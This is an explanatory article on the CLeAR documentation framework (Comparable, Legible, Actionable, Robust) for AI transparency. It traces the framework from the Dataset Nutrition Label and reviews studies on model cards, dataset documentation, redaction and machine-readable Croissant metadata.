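# The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency

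## From nutrition labels for datasets to principles for all AI documentation

The CLeAR Documentation Framework is a set of four principles for AI documentation, the written record of how people made a dataset, model or AI system, what it is for and where it falls short. Harvard's Shorenstein Center on Media, Politics and Public Policy published it on 21 May 2024 in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024), a paper by thirteen authors from universities, technology companies and independent research. CLeAR stands for Comparable, Legible, Actionable and Robust. In the paper's definitions, comparable documentation follows a consistent, well-defined format, so that readers can compare one record with another. Legible documentation is clear to its intended audience, and actionable documentation has practical value for that audience. Robust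 documentation lasts because somebody keeps it up to date.

The paper belongs to the Center's discussion series. The Center publishes these papers to draw feedback and start debate and does not formally review them, so the framework rests on its authors' experience and the studies they cite.

### What there is to document, and who designed the forms

A dataset is a collection of records or examples. A machine learning model finds statistical patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. An AI system is the product people interact with, and it contains one or more models, usually with other software. In a tool for screening job applicants, the dataset might be past résumés, the model a formula that scores new ones, and the system the website where a recruiter sees the scores. Faults can enter at each level. Chmielinski, in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, a later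 talk with the same title as the report, traces the bias of Amazon's hiring tool against women to the historical résumés it was trained on, which a description of the software alone would have left out.

Researchers and companies have created documentation formats for datasets, models and whole AI systems. A datasheet contains answers to a long list of questions about a dataset, from why it was created to how it is maintained. The Dataset Nutrition Label is a much shorter standard summary of a dataset's contents, intended uses and known risks. A model card is a short document with a model's intended use, test results and limitations. IBM's FactSheets cover AI services, and teams can customise the questions. A system card describes a whole AI system; Meta's cards, for example, explain to general readers how products such as the Instagram feed work. Chmielinski and colleagues include an overview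 of sixteen such tools, adapted from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face: seven for data, four for models and methods, and five for systems. Impact assessments are a related practice for evaluating how a system could affect people and communities, usually before development starts. Development teams write them mostly for internal use.

Eight of the CLeAR report's thirteen authors have worked on a documentation format, and together they helped design a good part of the formats on that list. Kasia Chmielinski and Sarah Newman co-founded the Data Nutrition Project, which created the Dataset Nutrition Label, according to the Shorenstein Center's *New Report Provides Framework for Transparency in AI Systems*. Five of the thirteen authors list the project as an affiliation. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote the paper that introduced datasheets, Margaret Mitchell the one for model cards, Michael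 Hind the one for FactSheets, and Emily McReynolds the one for system cards. Julia Stoyanovich designed a label for rankings, and Angelina McMillan-Major worked on data statements, a format for language data.

This background is an asset, since few outsiders have watched so many organisations try to fill in these forms. But the authors also stand to gain reputation, and users for their tools, if documentation spreads, and more so if the law requires it, as they recommend. They state their involvement openly. The comments on their text also came largely from within the field. Of the four colleagues they thank for feedback, three had helped to create a documentation format themselves (Emily Bender data statements, Mahima Pushkarna Data Cards and Kush Varshney FactSheets).

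### Two generations of the Dataset Nutrition Label

The work that led to CLeAR began with the problem of "found data", datasets that people pick up online with no good way to judge whether they are fit to use. In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Chmielinski recalls discussing this problem over snacks with a team of fellows at Harvard and MIT when the conversation turned to food labels. They realised that being used to these labels sometimes made them hesitate before eating something without one. A label for datasets might likewise help people judge the data it describes and, in time, make them wary of data without a label.

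Four months later they had a prototype. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, designed it for data specialists who are choosing data and have not yet trained a model. Developers tended to look for bias only after a model was in use, when repairs cost more and the harm might already have happened. The team ran an anonymous online survey to show how few standard practices existed at the earlier stage, and 74% of respondents said their organisation had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building a model. Some 47% did some analysis at that stage anyway, and 59% relied mainly on experience and self-teaching. The survey is weak evidence, since Holland and colleagues concede that it had a limited reach and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector.

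Their label has seven modules, of which only Metadata is compulsory:

- Metadata: the basic facts, such as file format, size, licence and share of missing cells.
- Provenance: the source, contact details and version history.
- Variables: a description in words of each column.
- Statistics: simple summary figures for the columns.
- Pair Plots: charts that set any two columns against each other.
- Probabilistic Model: synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset, useful where real records are sparse.
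- Ground Truth Correlations: a comparison between the dataset and an outside source that the label's makers trust, such as the census.

Holland and colleagues tried all seven modules on Dollars for Docs, a ProPublica database of payments that drug and device companies made to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. For the Ground Truth module, they matched the payments by zip code with the 2010 census and calculated how payments varied with the local population. Payments correlated slightly positively with white zip codes and slightly negatively with rural ones. A developer unaware of this pattern could train a model that reproduced it. The label can reveal such a pattern, but a specialist still has to find out why it exists. The module also depends on the quality of its reference data, and Holland and colleagues warn that comparison with flawed data could do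 harm. They limited the prototype to tables of fewer than 10,000 rows and left open whether the approach would work for other kinds of data.

The team found a different weakness when it asked data scientists, product managers and dataset owners for their views. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman et al., 2022), written in 2020, reports that no single static label could be relevant to everyone who might use a dataset. Practitioners had a particular use in mind and wanted to know what could go wrong with it. Many wanted to do the right thing but had neither the time nor the expertise to look for those problems.

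So the team rebuilt the label around use. One pane still gives an overview of the facts, and another holds longer written answers, many of them to questions from datasheets. In a new pane of use cases and alerts, a user picks an intended use and then a prediction method, and the label displays only the warnings relevant to that combination, with a colour showing whether there is a known remedy. Chmielinski compares this to an allergen warning rather than a list of ingredients. For example, the label for a New York City housing dataset lists predicting rent-stabilised units as a possible use, warns that some of the unit counts are estimates, and explains how to find and remove those estimates.

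The redesign requires someone to think of a dataset's uses in advance, so the label doesn't flag harms that arise from unlisted uses. Written judgements also replaced most of the statistics in the 2018 label, though the team hoped to bring the statistics back later. The team put a date on each label but had no full solution for datasets that keep changing. A third generation, which Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* lists for launch in early 2023, keeps the emphasis on use and adds quick-reference badges for matters such as ethical review.

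### From a label's properties to four principles

Stoyanovich had been working since 2016 on a separate label for ranking algorithms. *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, a 2018 blog post by Stoyanovich and Howe, describes the resulting tool, Ranking Facts, using a ranking of computer science departments as the example. The tool builds the label automatically. One part of the label, the recipe, gives the scoring formula and the weight of each attribute. Another part, the ingredients, lists the attributes that most affected the outcome, which may not be those with the largest weights in the recipe. Other parts show whether small changes in the data would reorder the list, whether the ranking treats groups equally by several fairness measures, and how diverse it is.

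The post's more lasting contribution was a list of seven properties that separate a nutritional label from ordinary "data about data". The CLeAR authors link their own principles to that list in a footnote:

| Property | What Stoyanovich and Howe mean by it | CLeAR principle |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | The label is short, simple and clear, and leaves out the full history of processing steps | Legible |
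| Consultative | It gives people information they can act on | Actionable |
| Comparable | It lets people compare related products, which implies a standard | Not in the footnote, though CLeAR has a principle of the same name |
| Concrete | It has enough detail for a technical decision on whether to use the data | Actionable |
| Computable | Software can read it, for example to find data or warn of misuse | Robust |
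| Composable | Labels can combine when datasets combine | Robust |
| Concomitant | The label travels with the dataset and changes as the data change | Robust |

Composability is hard because biases can interact when datasets merge. Suppose two datasets each cover 1,000 people, 200 of them from a minority group, and a developer keeps only the people who appear in both. If 400 people from the majority overlap but only 20 from the minority, the minority's share drops from 20% to under 5%. Combining the two original labels would therefore mislead readers about the merged dataset, even though each label was accurate.

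Chmielinski and colleagues call the mapping loose, and it is loosest for Robust, where a principle about upkeep sits beside three properties about software. A PDF revised every week could satisfy the principle even though no program could merge it with another record, and a machine-readable label could be years out of date. The Dataset Nutrition Label falls short on the last property in the table because, as Chmielinski notes in the talk, it carries dates and contacts but is not attached to the dataset.

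CLeAR extends the aims of a label (quick comparison, plain reading and practical use), along with the need for upkeep, to documentation in any format and at any level, from a datasheet to a system card. It includes no new label or template, and the paper says outright that no one form will suit every case, which applies the lesson of the 2020 redesign on a larger scale. The drawback is that four general principles specify much less than a form does. Two teams could both follow CLeAR and produce documents that nobody could compare, unless they first agreed on a format.

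### How far the food comparison holds

A food label works because it uses common units and relies on rules that shoppers never see. *The Lows and Highs of Percent Daily Value*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that Daily Values are reference amounts of each nutrient, in grams, milligrams or micrograms, to reach or not to exceed in a day. Shoppers can therefore use the FDA's rule that 5% of the Daily Value or less in a serving is low and 20% or more is high. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an item that weighs at least 67% but less than 200% of the reference amount for its category counts as one serving, so a company cannot lower the amounts on a muffin's label by calling half the muffin a serving.

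Datasets have no standard units like those on food labels. The 2018 Dataset Nutrition Label includes the percentage of missing cells, but nobody could sensibly call 5% low and 20% high for all data. Missing cells in a column that a model ignores do no damage, but the same number could ruin a medical model if they fall mostly on elderly patients. A Daily Value for datasets would therefore have to be different for every purpose.

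Congress required the Nutrition Facts panel on food in 1990, but no comparable law covered datasets when Holland and colleagues borrowed the idea. Evidence from front-of-pack labels suggests that a mandate matters a great deal. Three years after New Zealand adopted a voluntary label, 28% of products carried it, compared with 93% under Chile's compulsory scheme, according to a research summary from the University of Pennsylvania. Companies also put voluntary labels more often on their healthier products. If dataset publishers behave the same way, they will be least likely to label the data that most needs a warning.

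Holland and colleagues thought that food labels change behaviour, citing surveys in which more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel and about a third had stopped buying a food because of it. Studies that measure behaviour find much smaller effects. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) pooled sixteen randomised studies with 9,850 participants in a Cochrane review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*. People shown calorie labels chose 11 fewer kilocalories in an average meal of 600, a cut of 1.8%, and the reviewers rate that evidence as high in certainty. Eight studies of what people ate suggest a larger drop of 35 kilocalories, or 5.9%, but with low certainty, since most took place in laboratories over short periods. Most of the 25 studies in the review tested calorie counts on menus, which are simpler than the full panel that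 inspired the dataset label. An effect of this size can still matter across a whole population, but it is a modest precedent for a label meant to change how a few specialists choose their data.

The review did not cover how companies respond to labels, which may be the more important effect for datasets, because the Data Nutrition Project hoped that labels would push publishers to collect better data in the first place. The food evidence on this is more encouraging, but it depends on the type of label. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 systematic review, covers 26 articles on whether companies changed their recipes. Two studies of labels that only list amounts found no effect. Among the articles on labels that interpret the amounts for the shopper, as traffic-light colours do, all but one found some change, most often less sodium, though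 the extent varied. This suggests that the colour-coded alerts of the second-generation dataset label are more likely to influence publishers than the tables and charts of the 2018 version.

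## Comparable and legible documentation

Chmielinski and colleagues define comparable documentation as following "a discrete, well-defined format in process, content, and presentation". Content is the facts in the record, and presentation is how they are set out. Process covers when a team starts documenting, what expertise it draws on and how it keeps the record accurate.

Process matters because two teams can fill in the same form and produce records of very different quality. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked IBM developers to write FactSheets for models they had already built. In one case, working out how a data scientist had transformed a table of only 1,000 rows took several hours over two days, even though the data scientist was still available to help. Notes taken during the work would have provided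 the answer immediately.

Chmielinski and colleagues propose a base set of information that all documentation should share, but they name only three items: intended use for everything, plus source and licence for datasets. They expect the rest to vary by domain. For example, documentation for a speech dataset may need to list the dialect in each clip, which wouldn't apply to a collection of photographs.

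### How a shared field can mislead

Their main example compares software that looks for cancer in medical scans with an email spam filter. Both sort items into two groups, so a common form could ask both for accuracy, the share of items sorted correctly. Suppose that 10 scans out of 1,000 show cancer. A model that never flags anything gets the 990 healthy scans right and is 99% accurate, yet its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it finds, is zero. A far more useful model can have a lower accuracy:

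| | Model that flags nothing | Model that finds most cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Healthy scans wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |

The accuracy field would be easy to compare and would put the useless model on top.

Chmielinski and colleagues therefore suggest sensitivity as the main measure for scans, where missing a cancer is very harmful, and accuracy for spam, where losing a real email can be as bad as letting junk through. Spam is also common, so a useless filter gets a low accuracy score. If half of all emails are spam, a filter that blocks nothing is only 50% accurate. Sensitivity can mislead too, since a model that flags every scan scores 100%, so a form for cancer software would also need a figure for false alarms. Raw counts like those in the first two rows would let readers calculate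 whichever measure they prefer. Someone who knows the field would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more cancer.

Even with the right measure, results are comparable only if people test in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers or the "temperature", which controls how random those answers are. In 181 cases, several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs of model and benchmark (a standard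 test) with more than one reporter, so it is unclear how common serious disagreement is. For 98.2% of pairs there was only one reporter, so readers had no other score to check against.

### How comparable current documents are

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models from 2025 and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. The leading companies emphasised different subjects. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on how the model refuses requests and resists attacks, Meta's for Llama 4 gave a lot of space to its environmental footprint, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests. A customer would struggle to compare the three models using these documents.

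Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the model cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under 8. These counts overstate the problem for a human reader, who can see that "Usage" and "How to use" mean much the same. The variation is a bigger obstacle for software that has to find the same fact in thousands of cards.

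Missing content is harder to work around. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs, but only about 65% covered safety tests and about 60% covered bias or unsuitable uses, often superficially. Some cards also omit intended use, the one item that CLeAR expects everywhere. A keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12 of 18 popular model cards. The check is crude and the sample small, but popular cards are probably among the better ones.

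*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) tried to make dataset documentation comparable after it was already written, by applying the same 143 questions to every document. One question is whether the document mentions that people consented to the use of their data. Each answer is "not applicable", "no", "yes" or "yes with evidence or justification". A document that says consent was voluntary gets a "yes", and one that also reproduces the message participants received gets a "yes with evidence". A "yes" shows only that the document mentions something, so an auditor would still have to judge whether the consent was real.

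The team applied this scheme to 114 datasets that include human voices. They expected to find little, so they scored broad categories instead of all 143 questions. A "yes" to any of the nine questions on consent, for example, counted for the whole category. This made the datasets easy to compare, but a passing mention of consent scored the same as a full account. Even with this lenient scoring, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets documented. Most also documented something about where the data came from. The documentation for datasets scraped from the web included almost nothing on consent or privacy.

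CLeAR specifically requires two items for datasets, source and licence, and dataset makers already tend to record both. A rule that covered only these would make existing information easier to compare but add little of the information that is missing.

### What a common format costs

Chmielinski and colleagues accept that making documentation more comparable always involves a tradeoff, and they give two formats as examples. All Dataset Nutrition Labels use the same questions, so readers can compare them easily, but some of the questions are irrelevant to some datasets. FactSheets use custom questions that fit the product better, but one team's FactSheet may lack the fields that a reader wants to compare with another's.

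A common format can also clash with the tools people already use. Developers are more likely to write documentation if it fits into their normal work, but that work differs between companies and even between teams. One of the six data scientists whom Hind and colleagues interviewed wanted a summary inside the notebook where they wrote their code, and another wanted it in their testing software. Three of the six hoped to use the documents to compare models, which becomes harder if everyone documents in the way most convenient for them.

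With so few fixed fields, two model cards could both state an intended use, as CLeAR asks, and have nothing else in common. Chmielinski and colleagues' reply is that no single format fits every case, and there is good evidence for this. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed a healthcare organisation for three months while it wrote FactSheets for four models. They asked ten readers of the finished documents what was missing, and the answers depended heavily on the reader's job:

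- A product manager wanted prices and a list of existing customers.
- A regulatory specialist wanted the known risks and what the team had done about them.
- A data scientist wanted a history of past evaluations.
- A business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good score.

All three researchers worked for IBM and had an interest in showing that the method worked, but that probably doesn't explain why a product manager and a data scientist asked for different things.

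However, the same study suggests that the common core could be larger. Descriptions of a model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs were useful in healthcare, as they had been in other fields. The organisation also reused its first template for the other three models with little extra work, although the models were of very different types. One team member would have liked a "minimum set of fields" to start from. Piorkowski and colleagues expect most organisations to settle on a shared base with extensions for each domain. Mamirov and colleagues propose a base of 20 to 30 fields, including the exact names of benchmarks and the known areas of risk.

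Chmielinski and colleagues are therefore right to reject one complete form for everything, but their reply doesn't explain why the core should be so small. A longer core would fit their framework as long as teams could add to it. Someone also needs to be responsible for the domain-specific part. Unless somebody decides which measures all cancer-imaging software must report, the documentation for two such products will share no more fields than the documentation for a cancer detector and a spam filter.

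### Legible to whom?

Because CLeAR ties legibility to the intended audience, the same document can be legible to one person and not to another. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), for example, one participant said model cards looked like a summary of an academic paper, and another called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was not sure what a client would need.

The principle also requires more than plain language. Chmielinski and colleagues want developers to state openly what they don't know, what is uncertain and what needs improvement, wherever this affects the intended use, and to say that updates will follow. For example, a page might explain in simple words how well a cancer model works but omit that nobody has tried it on images from older scanners. A patient could understand every sentence and still be misled. Simple writing can also cover the wrong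 subject. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) criticizes developers for writing model cards mainly about intended use and technical performance, with no standard way to report how a system affects people.

The right amount of detail depends on the reader too. Meta's system cards are short and easy to follow, but they leave out the architecture and training steps that an engineer would need. A completed datasheet is likely to be too long and technical for a general reader. But Chmielinski et al. point out that some outsiders, such as regulators, may need more background and definitions than the team's own colleagues.

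The CLeAR Documentation Framework proposes writing separate versions for different audiences, or layering the documentation so that a short summary comes before the technical detail. Separate versions make comparison harder, because a patient's guide to one product will share few fields with an engineer's guide to another. They also need more upkeep. If new tests show that a model finds 80% of cancers instead of 90%, a company with three versions has to correct all three, and if it forgets one, patients and regulators will read different figures. Hind and colleagues found that when readers needed the same fact at different levels of detail, the prospect of writing it several times discouraged people. Layered documentation keeps everything in one place, but somebody still has to revise the summary whenever the detail changes.

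A tool built by Reuel and colleagues can do part of this work. It keeps one record of each test result and displays it in two ways. Researchers see the exact settings and which of them are missing, while other readers see a plain-language summary, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both views come from the same record, so they stay consistent, and readers learn about gaps even if the developer would rather not mention them. But the tool can't fill those gaps. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the team looked for, and the team has yet to test systematically how well people can use the summaries.

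### Do readers do better with short documents?

Chmielinski and colleagues recommend testing whether documentation helps its audience. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Impact Assessment Card*, which condensed the impact assessment of an AI system into a short card with plain language and simple charts. They recruited 235 people in the United States, including 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. The study used two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads licence plates. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other. After each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system, and two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used.

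| Group | Email quality out of 5, card | Email quality out of 5, report | Average time, card | Average time, report | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (65) | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts (65) | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| General public (105) | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s | 70% |

Every group wrote better emails in less time with the card, and members of the public who used the card scored higher than developers and compliance experts who used the report. This is good evidence that a short, well-organised document helps people make an argument, but weaker evidence that it helps them understand the system. The graders rewarded specific and varied points about data, benefits, risks and remedies, which the card sets out under clear headings, and the study did not separately test whether participants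 had understood the system correctly. The graders had also helped to develop the card, though the blind grading limits the effect of any bias.

Other studies mostly asked people what they liked. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 93.5% of responses favoured a restructured model card over the original for quick understanding, but people can prefer a document and still misread it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about prototype labels for AI models. One interviewee found them "informative at a glance", but the interviewees didn't agree on who the labels were for, which makes it hard to test whether they are legible in CLeAR's sense.

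Short documentation also has drawbacks. Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. In Bogucka and colleagues' own experiment, 42% of the developers and compliance experts preferred the full report, and some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. Bogucka and colleagues don't want cards to replace reports, especially where a company has to prove that it complies with the law. They suggest combining the two but have not yet tested a combined version.

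## Actionable and robust documentation

How much a document should contain depends on what its reader has to do. To be actionable in CLeAR's sense, it needs enough detail of the right kind for that reader to make an informed decision. Chmielinski and colleagues distinguish three readers, whose needs are easy to see in a hospital that is considering software to find cancer in scans:

- A data scientist has to judge whether the software will work on the hospital's own patients, and needs test results and the methods behind them.
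- A compliance officer has to judge whether the hospital may lawfully use it, and needs the licence and the provenance (where the data came from and what happened to it).
- A patient may mainly want to know whether the software misses more cancers in people like her.

A table of test scores could give the data scientist enough information to decide but leave the other two with nothing to act on. Even if the patient learns that the software does badly for her age group, she can use that information only if the hospital lets her ask a radiologist to read the scan.

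Chmielinski and colleagues warn that a very short document can leave out important content and a very dense one is harder to use. One way to decide what to include is to ask which facts would change the reader's decision. Someone picking a dataset needs to know which uses the data can't support, but can usually manage without a history of every cleaning step.

### What dataset users can find out

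Popular datasets often lack this kind of information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 25 popular datasets on each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They read only each dataset's download page and marked each item of information as present, absent or not applicable.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
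|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| A contact for the owner | 30% |
| Consent of the people in the data | 5% (of the 38 datasets about people) |
| Uses the creators advise against | 2% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Readers could learn how other people had used a dataset but almost never which uses to avoid. None of the 100 pages included the pair plot, probabilistic model or ground truth correlation modules of the 2018 Dataset Nutrition Label.

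Site design made a large difference. Links to papers that use the data appeared for 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of the UC Irvine ones, but for none on Kaggle or OpenML. Rondina and colleagues conclude that sites can improve documentation by building the right fields into their pages. Their data are old, since the study first appeared at a 2023 conference, and they checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

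Even a completed field may not be enough to base a decision on. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue that datasheets describe how people made a dataset but include no standard for judging its quality. They propose DataRubrics, a scheme with ten dimensions, such as the source of the data, the expertise of the annotators (the people or models that label it) and the checks on their work. Every answer must include a reason and a reference to the supporting passage, so that readers can verify the answer.

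The team tried the scheme on 100 papers submitted to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. One expert annotated each paper and another reviewed the annotations. When the team rechecked 100 of these annotations with an AI model's help, 26% were wrong despite the review. Experts often recorded human-written labels as model-generated. The exact error rate is uncertain because the sample is small and the AI model made similar mistakes. But if specialists with detailed instructions misread papers this often, ordinary users probably do too.

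DataRubrics makes the questions more precise, but readers still have to use their own judgement. Winata and colleagues say that a dataset must be judged by its purpose, and a small dataset may be enough for one study but useless for another.

### When full disclosure would do harm

Some owners deliberately leave information out of their documentation. The Sovereign Bodies Institute keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people, with cases from 1900 to the present. Its public documentation is a data dictionary, which lists the fields but not the records. According to the Institute's *About the Data*, these fields include the victim's name and tribal affiliation, the perpetrator's relationship to the victim, any conviction, and whether the case occurred on tribal, rural or urban land. The Institute chooses the fields in ongoing consultation with Indigenous communities.

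Anyone who wants the records has to apply. The Sovereign Bodies Institute's *Request Data* requires applicants to state who they are, which data they need, how they will use it and by when. The Institute refuses people who haven't shown they can handle the data carefully, partly out of respect for the families. It processes requests in January and July, so one that arrives in early August may wait five months. Applicants can appeal to the Institute's Board.

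Chmielinski and colleagues present this as a choice of privacy over actionability. That is true for a researcher who wants to study how courts treat these cases, because the dictionary shows that the database covers convictions but doesn't say how many cases have a known outcome. Publishing such totals might help, though a count of one in a small community could identify a family. But the two pages are quite actionable for someone deciding whether to apply, because they show what the database covers and what a request should contain.

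### Who decides what to withhold

Chmielinski and colleagues would let the owners and developers of any dataset, model or system redact four kinds of information from its documentation: personal details; trade secrets and other intellectual property; information that could lead to security breaches, misuse or fraud; and "essential information or design elements" whose release would make the organisation less competitive. They expect regulation to determine eventually what the documentation must include, and they leave the decision to the owner where no rule applies.

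The competitiveness category is the easiest to abuse. For example, a high error rate for older patients would deter buyers, so a company could try to withhold it by claiming that it is commercially sensitive. The framework doesn't call for owners to mark what they removed, give a reason or let an outsider review the decision. The Sovereign Bodies Institute also decides which of its own data to share, but it publishes its data-sharing protocols, offers an appeal and withholds records to protect families.

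A redacted document can still support an audit, depending on what the auditor is checking. Suppose a company sells a tool for screening job applicants and keeps the scoring formula secret. If its documentation shows that the tool passed 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, an auditor can see that women passed at half the rate of men and demand an explanation. Without the formula, the auditor may not be able to find the cause, such as a penalty for career breaks. If the company also removes the pass rates, the auditor can't use the document to detect the disparity.

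As a compromise, a company could give auditors the full record in confidence and publish a version that marks and explains every removal. This would fit the framework, which already allows different versions for different readers. The auditors would still need access to the tool or its test data to confirm the company's figures.

### The cost of keeping documentation up to date

In CLeAR, "robust" describes documentation that an organisation sustains over time and keeps up to date. In machine learning, the word usually describes a model that keeps working when its inputs are unusual or tampered with. A model's documentation can be robust when the model is not, and vice versa.

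Keeping documentation up to date takes time from people with different skills. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work between a developer, someone who understands how technology affects society (such as a lawyer or ethicist), and a project organiser who is the contact for updates. One person can fill several roles, but a small team may have nobody qualified to write about social effects.

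To show how much work documentation can take, Chmielinski and colleagues cite a finding from Hugging Face that the most useful parts of a model card, on bias, risks and limitations, are also the hardest to write. The finding comes from Hugging Face's 2022 *User Studies*, which surveyed only eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer and a research intern. They ranked the bias, risks and limitations section second in the order they would read a model card, and as the most difficult section to write. Reading order is only a rough guide to usefulness, and in response to an open question about what they needed to know about a model, people most often mentioned its task. The claim that the section is hard to write is more plausible, because developers have to investigate possible harms before describing them.

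Hugging Face responded by suggesting text from the limitations sections of existing cards for similar models. This makes a card easier to start, but a developer could leave the suggested text unchanged, and the card would then look complete without containing anything specific to the model.

There is less evidence on whether people update model cards after publishing them. In a personal project, *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schoelzel looked closely at a few models and saw that the amount of text in their cards changed little after the first finished version. Some of those models may not have needed changes, and Schoelzel calls the evidence anecdotal.

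### Merged datasets and machine-readable metadata

CLeAR loosely links its Robust principle to three software properties of a label: being machine-readable, combining with other labels and staying with the data as it moves. Regular updates alone don't give a label these properties.

This matters when people merge datasets. In the earlier example, a minority group made up 20% of each 1,000-person dataset but only 4.8% (20 of 420) of the people who appeared in both. Updating the labels wouldn't help, because both are still accurate.

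Making the labels machine-readable wouldn't be enough either. From the two labels and the total of 420, a program could work out only that the merged data contain between 0 and 200 people from the group, or 0% to 48%. To find the true figure, it would have to count the merged records and write a new label. Combining labels is easier when a developer pools two datasets with nobody in common, since 400 people out of 2,000 is still 20%.

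The most widely used format for such labels is Croissant, a standard maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. It is for machine-readable metadata, which is documentation in a fixed data format that software can search, check and combine. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, and sites such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support the format.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) covers much of what CLeAR's definition leaves out. A Croissant record can include a checksum for each file, a code calculated from the file's contents, so software can detect when a file has changed and no longer matches its record. The record can also name the datasets that a new dataset was derived from. In the example above, this would direct a user to both original labels, but somebody would still have to calculate the 4.8% and enter it.

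Datasets that keep growing are harder to handle. The specification advises against using checksums for files that are still changing, and against issuing a new version number when the only change is more recent data. This is sensible for a file of daily share prices. But if a record gives the average age of the people in a dataset, that figure could become wrong as people are added, with no new version number to alert the user.

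Croissant also requires less content than CLeAR. A valid record must include a licence, but the intended use and original source of the data are optional, so it could lack two of the three items that Chmielinski and colleagues expect in all dataset documentation. The figure of 700,000 shows how widely the format is used but doesn't measure how much the records contain. Machine-readable records for models have similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined lists of components generated for about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and found that only 39% of the lists included information about datasets.

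Version 1.1 of Croissant, released in early 2026, can also carry rules on use, such as a tag for non-commercial use only. Such a tag prevents commercial use only if a program checks it and refuses the request, so MLCommons goes too far in describing the format as "an active enforcer of data governance". Croissant's own specification leaves the interpretation of terms from outside vocabularies, including those for usage rules, to whoever uses the file. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) makes a related criticism of Croissant's responsible-AI fields, which cover matters such as data collection and limitations. It argues that these fields record what an auditor should know, but that a program cannot evaluate them to approve or refuse a request.

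A standard metadata record can still help owners who can't share their data. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates Croissant metadata for datasets, many of them biomedical, whose rules forbid uploading. The tool describes the files and their structure, but includes responsible-AI information only if the user supplies it.

### Can software fill in the record?

AI models could reduce the work of documenting datasets by extracting metadata from the papers that introduce them. The need is growing because NeurIPS made responsible-AI metadata in Croissant format compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 602 papers and 30 Croissant fields. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers checked an AI model's draft answers against the text. Nobody checked the AI-written answers for the other 500.

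The best of the 24 systems scored 0.709 out of 1 on 88 of the checked papers. It read the whole paper and filled in every field in one pass. Systems that split the job into several steps did worse with the same model, and missed 11% to 15% of the responsible-AI information in the papers, compared with 2.4% for the single pass. The hardest fields were those that needed long answers drawn from several parts of a paper. The volunteers also disagreed most on some of these fields, so part of the problem is how the standard defines them.

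The scores are approximate. An AI model graded the long answers, and on 200 difficult cases it agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time. Two human graders agreed with each other about as often (72%), but when the AI grader was wrong, it was usually too generous. The reference answers also started as AI drafts, which may favour similar models.

When volunteers found fault with a draft, the most common problem was an incomplete answer (43% of the flagged ratings), while only 9.7% involved invented information. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reviewer can check a doubtful statement against the paper but has to read the whole paper to notice that something is missing.

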